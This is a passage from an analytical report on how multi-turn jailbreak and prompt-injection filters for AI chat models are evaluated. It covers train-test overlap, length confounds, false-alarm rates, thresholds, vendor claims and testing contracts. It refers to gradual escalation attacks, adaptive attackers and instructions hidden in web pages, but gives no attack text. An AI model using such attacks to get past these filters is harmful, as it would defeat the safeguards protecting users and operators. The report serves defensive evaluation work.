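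The Zscaler detector had an easier test than Claude because its test data resembled its training data. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared an opening, an ending or certain messages with the training set. But the harmless conversations in both sets came largely from the same sources, and both sets included the same types of generated attack. The researchers generated about 55 percent of the test attacks themselves. Claude had no special training on these sources, which partly explains its lower score.

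DeepContext's lead may also come more from its training than from its memory. On single messages, where there was no earlier conversation to use, it had an F1 of 0.98, and the next best filter had 0.88. Albrethsen and colleagues report no test of DeepContext with its memory switched off, which would separate the two explanations.

Conversation length can also make a detector look better than it is. In the original CoSafe data, every gradual attack has three user messages and every conversation in the comparison group has one, so counting messages gives a perfect AUROC of 1.0. GPT-4o-mini, which read the text, scored only 0.659. A simple formula that Mishra and colleagues built from their three signals scored 0.9999, but its AUROC fell to 0.083 when they replaced the comparison group with harmless chats of the same length. The formula rated conversations as more suspicious when they changed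 topic, and ordinary users changed topic more than attackers did.

This matters most for detectors that read or remember whole conversations, because they can learn to treat length as a sign of an attack. To guard against this, Hu and colleagues included 278 long harmless conversations in their test. But these make up only 3.4 percent of the harmless set, and the researchers do not report a separate false-alarm rate for them. The detector raised about 231 false alarms in all, or 2.8 percent of the harmless set, so its false-alarm rate on the long conversations could still be very high.

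The researchers also found that the detector gave late messages up to 16 times as much attention in attacks as in harmless conversations. They interpret this as evidence that it learned to recognise escalation. The difference could partly be an effect of conversation length, since a short conversation has no 21st message.

Of the studies compared here, only the one by Wang and colleagues let the attacker respond to the filter. The attacker in the Conf-Guard study adapted to the model's answers, but the researchers applied the filters to the finished conversations. Hu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. Their 92 percent recall is compatible with X-Teaming's 95 percent success rate because only the latter comes from an adaptive test.

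### The cost in delay and false alarms

Keeping a running record of the conversation is usually faster than rereading it. Albrethsen and colleagues measured an average of 19 milliseconds per turn for DeepContext, 43 for Llama Guard 4 and 64 for Qwen3Guard on the same powerful graphics processor. GPT-5 nano took 317 milliseconds, including the time to reach OpenAI's servers. Two small detectors that read no history took 4 milliseconds. Most users wouldn't notice any of these delays in a chat, although DeepContext took almost half a second on a computer without a graphics processor.

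A running record saves time only if the software also avoids rereading the whole conversation to calculate its signals. CRA-Net's own network takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation. But the version that Mishra and colleagues timed recalculates its three signals from the whole conversation at every turn, which takes 73 milliseconds per turn when the conversation is eight turns long and 1,743 milliseconds when it is 128 turns long.

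Filters that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict are slower still. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GuardReasoner's dialogue version had the lowest success rate on the recorded attacks and added the longest delay of any filter. Hu and colleagues describe their design as efficient but report no delay measurements.

False alarms are probably the bigger drawback. At the Zscaler detector's published rates, if one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alert in 31 would be correct. The actual share could be lower, because the researchers checked each conversation once, at the end, but a live product would check after every message. Albrethsen and colleagues say that DeepContext's false alarms included complex requests to operate other software, so a company that uses an assistant for technical work might get more false alarms than the average rate suggests.

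The number of false alarms can also change abruptly with the threshold. One version of CRA-Net flagged every ordinary chat in a sample at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. Mishra and colleagues also report that recall on their synthetic attacks rose from 90 to 100 percent at the higher threshold. Raising the threshold can't increase recall if the scores stay the same, so the 90 percent is probably the target rather than a measurement. A company could avoid the worst false alarm rates by using its own harmless conversations to set the threshold, but it would need to recheck it whenever its users or its model changed.

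## Why vendor figures and outside tests disagree

Published scores for the same commercial filter can differ widely. Rival vendors have reported that Microsoft's Prompt Shields caught 0, 11, 28 and 33 percent of attacks, while in a fifth test, Microsoft's filters caught 84 percent. All of these figures could be correct, because the testers turned on different filters, sent them different text and chose different thresholds. Only two of the five tests included gradual attacks.

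### What vendors publish

Microsoft makes some of the broadest claims and offers little evidence for them. *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* promises "an unparalleled level of protection for AI models". Microsoft also says Prompt Shields has "contextual awareness", which it says helps the filter understand a user's intent and reduces false positives. It does not say that this context includes earlier turns in the conversation, though a buyer worried about gradual attacks might assume so. Microsoft describes two satisfied customers but gives no detection rate, false-positive rate or test data.

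Smaller vendors publish more numbers, perhaps because they have to win over buyers who already get a filter with their cloud service. NeuralTrust reports results for several detectors, including one for indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares DKnownAI Guard with filters from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. The researchers work for Beijing Caizhi Tech, which makes DKnownAI Guard.

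The table lists what each vendor claims for its own filter and the evidence it gives alongside the claim.

| Vendor and filter | Claim | Multi-turn test | Test data | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Prompt Shields | "Unparalleled level of protection" | None given | None given | "Fewer false positives", no figure |
| AWS, Bedrock Guardrails | Updates "address new attack vectors" | None given | None given | None given |
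| NeuralTrust, jailbreak detector | 92% detected | None given | 21,600 prompts from its own benchmark | 2.3% |
| NeuralTrust, indirect-injection detector | 99.8% detected | None given | 22,298 entries from the same collection as the training data | 0.6% |
| Li and colleagues, DKnownAI Guard | 96.5% detected | None described | 1,018 entries from eight public collections | 9.6% |
| GuardionAI, ModernGuard | 84.6% detected | Mixed with single messages | Number of prompts not given | 16.3% |
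| Albrethsen and colleagues, DeepContext | 83% detected | 210 attacks | Six named collections | 3.5%, derived |

The three highest detection rates come from tests whose descriptions mention no multi-turn attacks. DeepContext has the lowest rate in the table, but it is the only filter whose vendor reports a separate result for conversations. A buyer who compared only the percentages would rank it last, even though its test is the most relevant to multi-turn attacks.

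### Testing a filter on the wrong material

In the single-message part of the DeepContext study, Albrethsen and colleagues ran ten filters on JailbreakBench, a public test set. Prompt Shields scored zero, Amazon's prompt-attack filter caught 4 percent of the harmful examples, and Google's Model Armor caught 96 percent.

Despite its name, JailbreakBench's standard list consists mostly of plain requests. Half ask for harmful material, and half are harmless requests on similar subjects. Microsoft uses a separate harmful-content filter for plain harmful requests, so the zero result on this list is little evidence of how well Prompt Shields detects attempts to override rules.

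Even a better score on this set can be misleading. Protect AI's DeBERTa detector caught 57 percent of the harmful requests, but its precision was only 50 percent. Since half the requests are harmful, it must also have flagged about 57 percent of the harmless ones, which is no better than guessing. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught half of the harmful requests and flagged about 19 percent of the harmless ones, so it apparently reacts to subject matter, although Meta says it checks only for attempts to override instructions.

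The mismatch explains the zero but not every low score. NeuralTrust's test included attack types that Microsoft lists for Prompt Shields, and the filter caught 70 percent of the attempts to override instructions and 42 percent of the role-play attacks. Amazon's filter, at its most sensitive setting, caught 96 percent of the same override attempts and 90 percent of the role-play attacks. Language accounts for part of Microsoft's poor result. NeuralTrust tested nine languages, and Prompt Shields caught 46 percent of the English jailbreaks but 25 percent of the Turkish ones.

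Microsoft's score of 84 percent comes from Li and colleagues, who counted an attack as caught if either Prompt Shields or the harmful-content filter flagged it. They do not report how many attacks each filter caught, but several of their collections contain plain harmful questions, so the harmful-content filter probably accounts for much of the score. A company that bought Prompt Shields because of the 84 percent and left the other filter off could catch far fewer attacks than it expected.

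### Test data that resembles the training data

NeuralTrust tested two of its four products, the indirect-injection detector and a set of topic filters, on held-out parts of the datasets it had used for training. The detector in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* also scored well on held-out data from the same source as its training data, but did far worse on attacks from other sources.

NeuralTrust's own breakdown by source suggests how much the choice of test attacks could matter. The indirect-injection detector caught all 10,534 attacks from the two largest sources, which supplied 94 percent of the attacks in the test. It caught about 96 percent of the other 615. Its weakest result was on instructions hidden in pages that a web-browsing agent visits, where it caught 43 of 53, or 81 percent. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be between about 70 and 90 percent. For a company whose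 agent browses the web, the 81 percent figure is more relevant than the headline 99.8 percent.

The jailbreak detector's 92 percent is less affected by this problem, because NeuralTrust measured it on a separate benchmark. However, the company built that benchmark around its own categories of attack, and it releases a retrained model only if the new version beats the old one on "the benchmark". If this is the same benchmark that produced the published score, the score will tend to rise with each release, even if the detector gets no better at stopping real attacks. Luck in choosing between versions could add only a fraction of a point, since the test has 10,800 attacks, but repeatedly training the detector to fix its mistakes on the same categories could add much more.

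### Contests that one contestant runs

Li and colleagues drew 1,018 entries at random from eight public collections of attacks and harmful requests. Every entry was labelled malicious or harmful in its collection, but after human review of each one, the researchers decided that 166 posed no real threat, which left 852 attacks. They describe no entry as a multi-turn conversation, so the results don't measure how well guardrails catch gradual attacks.

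| Filter | Attacks caught, of 852 | Harmless entries allowed, of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 150 (90.4%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 145 (87.3%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 149 (89.8%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 142 (85.5%) |

DKnownAI Guard came first on both measures, but it beat Amazon's filter by only one harmless entry. The two would have tied if the reviewers had excluded a harmless entry that Amazon's filter blocked and DKnownAI Guard allowed. DKnownAI Guard's lead over Lakera on attacks is also uncertain. It missed 30 attacks and Lakera missed 40, so if they mostly missed different ones, the gap could easily be chance.

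A seller can influence a test like this without meaning to. Whoever labels the entries has to decide what counts as a threat "in real business scenarios", and a company presumably builds its product around its own view of that. A filter built around the same view as the reviewers' has an advantage. The researchers list the labelling before the filter tests, which suggests that the filters' results did not influence the labels. They do not report how many people reviewed each entry or how often the reviewers agreed.

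A different weakness in NeuralTrust's comparison is that the three filters flagged different shares of harmless prompts. The company says it leads Amazon by 18 percentage points and Microsoft by 59 "at matched false-positive rates", but its detector flagged 2.3 percent of 10,800 harmless prompts, or about 250. Amazon's and Microsoft's rates both round to 0.0 percent, or at most five prompts each.

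This difference could reverse the ranking for some buyers. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack and the harmless prompts resembled ordinary traffic, about one in 26 of NeuralTrust's alerts would be correct, compared with at least three in five of Amazon's. A bank that blocks every flagged prompt might reasonably prefer Amazon's filter, even though it misses more attacks.

For a fair comparison, NeuralTrust would have to raise its threshold until its false alarms were equally rare, and it could then miss many attacks it now catches. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.95 lowered its false-alarm rate only from 2.7 to 2.1 percent, so more than 200 harmless prompts scored above 0.95. NeuralTrust gives no detection rate for a higher threshold.

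### Thresholds and scales

The same filter can look excellent or nearly useless depending on its threshold. NeuralTrust also tested the cloud providers' harmful-content filters on 10,753 toxic messages:

| Filter | Most sensitive setting | Middle setting | Least sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock | 88.1% | 67.6% | 42.8% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 84.0% | 26.9% | 3.6% |

In these figures, neither filter flagged more than 0.1 percent of the harmless messages at any setting, which favors the most sensitive setting. In the test by Li and colleagues, however, Microsoft's two filters together wrongly flagged 14.5 percent of harmless entries, with the harmful-content filter at its most sensitive. This is probably because all of those entries came from attack collections and so looked a lot like attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline cases cause more false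 alarms than ordinary text does. A company's own false-alarm rate would depend on what share of its customers' messages are borderline.

Li and colleagues also applied different standards to different products. They counted any Microsoft severity score above zero as a detection, but only the two highest of Lakera's five confidence levels. Including the third level would have caught at least as many attacks, though it would probably have flagged more harmless entries too. Lakera would have ranked first if it had caught just 11 of the 40 attacks it missed.

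*SEA-SafeguardBench* compares products with different scales by converting each scale to a range from 0 to 1, with equal steps between levels. This assumes that every step on a product's scale represents the same increase in risk, which no vendor promises. With the common threshold of 0.5, Microsoft's filter would flag messages at level 4 of 7 or higher, and Google's would flag them at level 2 of 3 or higher. Lakera's middle level converts to exactly 0.5, so whether it is flagged depends on whether the tester counts scores equal to the threshold.

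The researchers' main measure avoids this problem. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how precision changes as the threshold moves and the filter catches more attacks. It depends only on the order of the scores, so the size of the steps does not matter. The researchers also report F1, which requires a threshold. The table compares the two measures for 600 English prompts.

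| Filter | AUPRC | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 68.1 | 5.2% |
| Lakera Guard | 82.4 | 78.3 | 12.4% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 57.5 | 7.2% |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 61.7 | 16.3% |

OpenAI's filter ranks first by AUPRC, but Lakera's ranks first by F1. Microsoft and Google also change places. OpenAI's filter put the prompts in a better order, but its threshold made it flag too few of the harmful ones. AUPRC is more relevant to buyers who can adjust the threshold, and F1 to those who plan to keep the tested setting. Two of the study's five researchers work at Google, but Google's product came last by AUPRC, so there is no sign that the connection helped it.

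The study also translated the same prompts into seven South-East Asian languages. Lakera's false-alarm rate was 3.2 percent in Thai and 23.1 percent in Vietnamese, so a vendor that reported a single rate could mislead customers in both countries. All the prompts are single-turn, and it is unknown how these thresholds would affect gradual attacks.

### Filters that change after the test

A test result applies to the version of the filter that was tested. AWS says it periodically updates the models behind Bedrock Guardrails, and that the updates "apply automatically and require no action on your part". Microsoft says it regularly adds new defences to Prompt Shields. The versions that Highflame tested for its February 2026 paper may therefore no longer be in use, even at companies that have not changed their settings.

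Automatic updates protect customers against new attacks without their having to install anything, but they also make it hard to find out why two tests disagree. Amazon might have improved its filter between Highflame's test and NeuralTrust's, which could help explain why the two tests found very different false-alarm rates. Nobody can check this without a record of the model version used in each test.

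Testers could record the model version for at least one product. Lakera can return it with each verdict, according to *Lakera Guard*, a Mozilla.ai guide for developers integrating the filter. The option is off by default.

An update can also make a filter worse for a particular customer, for example by flagging more harmless messages about that customer's subject matter. AWS recommends that customers "continue to test and validate" their guardrails, but few businesses are equipped to build and maintain the set of test conversations needed to check protection against gradual attacks.

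### What vendors can say in reply

Vendors have reasonable objections to a low score for one filter. The simplest is that they sell the filter as one layer of several. Microsoft describes Prompt Shields as "just one" of its content filters, and the insurer AXA added its own security layer on top of Microsoft's. A test of Prompt Shields alone does not measure what AXA's users would experience.

How much a second filter adds depends on whether it catches attacks that the first one misses. Suppose each of two filters catches 40 percent of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss 36 percent of attacks (60 percent of 60 percent), so together they catch 64 percent. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second filter catches no more attacks but may add false alarms. When both filters read only the newest message, they probably miss many of the same gradual attacks, because neither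 sees the earlier messages. The argument that other layers will catch what one filter misses is therefore a better response to the JailbreakBench result than to a poor result on conversations.

Vendors can also point out that customers choose the settings. Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard*, a guide to using Lakera's filter with gateway software, explains that the customer's Lakera policy controls which detectors run and at what thresholds. Wrtn, a Korean company that offers AI companions, told Microsoft that it values being able to turn filters on and off easily. A test of Lakera Guard or Azure measures one configuration, and a customer using another could get quite different results.

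This is a good reason to distrust a single score, but vendors could still publish detection and false-alarm rates at every setting, as NeuralTrust does at three thresholds for its own jailbreak detector. Microsoft and Amazon presumably have such figures for their filters, since they need some way to tell whether an update is an improvement.

The objection that public test sets go stale is harder to assess, because an old set can make scores too high or too low. Once a set is public, vendors can train on it and raise their scores without getting better at catching new attacks. But if attackers have abandoned the old techniques, a vendor that concentrates on current ones may score poorly on the outdated set. Private test sets avoid both problems as long as their owner keeps them up to date, but outsiders have to trust the owner, who in most published comparisons is also one of the vendors being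 tested.

### Who may publish a test

Some contracts limit what a tester can publish. AWS's service terms, as updated in May 2026, allow customers to test its services and publish the results only if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test and let AWS test their own products and publish those results.

These terms are fairly generous, and they don't explain why no university has published a test of Amazon's filter on gradual attacks. Requiring enough detail to repeat the test also helps readers, and the DeepContext paper doesn't provide that much detail. But the requirement is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a test set private, because repeating a test exactly may require the attack conversations, and vendors can train on those once they are public.

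AWS has stricter rules for beta and preview services. Customers may use their observations of these services only for internal evaluation, and AWS treats those observations as confidential. If AWS released a conversation-level filter as a preview, outsiders could not freely publish their findings until the general release.

Google may have required Cloud customers to get its written consent before publishing benchmark results. In *DeWitt Clause*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, a user quotes a Google Cloud term to that effect. The user was asking about Cloud Spanner, a database, and the term may have changed or may not apply to Model Armor. At least three groups have published scores for Model Armor anyway.

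### Buying an outside test

A company that doesn't want to rely on tests by its vendor or the vendor's rivals can pay a third party to test its guardrail. Mindgard (2026), a security company, launched a service called GuardBuster in May that does this. It attacks a customer's guardrails with several techniques, including multi-turn manipulation, and adapts to how they respond. Mindgard argues that vendors' accuracy figures can give false confidence because they come from narrow tests with familiar prompts.

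According to Mindgard's *GuardBuster*, the company tests guardrails inside the customer's own environment, with the models, tools and permissions they are meant to protect. This would remove several causes of disagreement, because the result would reflect the filters the customer has turned on, the thresholds it uses and the current version of the product. It could also reveal that the customer's software sends the filter only the newest message, which a laboratory test of the same product would miss.

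Mindgard has published no results from GuardBuster, so whether it does this well is unknown. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, says that guardrails with good benchmark scores "are failing against adaptive attackers", but the launch announcement names no product and gives no failure rate. Mindgard benefits if customers think guardrails are weak, because they then have more reason to buy tests. The announcement also doesn't mention measuring false alarms, so a customer who made a filter stricter after a bad result could block many harmless users without knowing it.

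GuardBuster is also unlikely to give other buyers much public evidence. Mindgard's *Master Services Agreement* (March 2026) bars customers from disclosing any result, or even a summary, to a third party without Mindgard's written consent. It makes exceptions for disclosures required by law and for those reasonably necessary to fix a problem, with the recipient bound to confidentiality. These are the company's general terms, and a GuardBuster contract could differ. Mindgard says the service will help customers "push back on vendors", but under the general terms a customer could show its guardrail vendor a bad result only to get the problem fixed or with Mindgard's permission.
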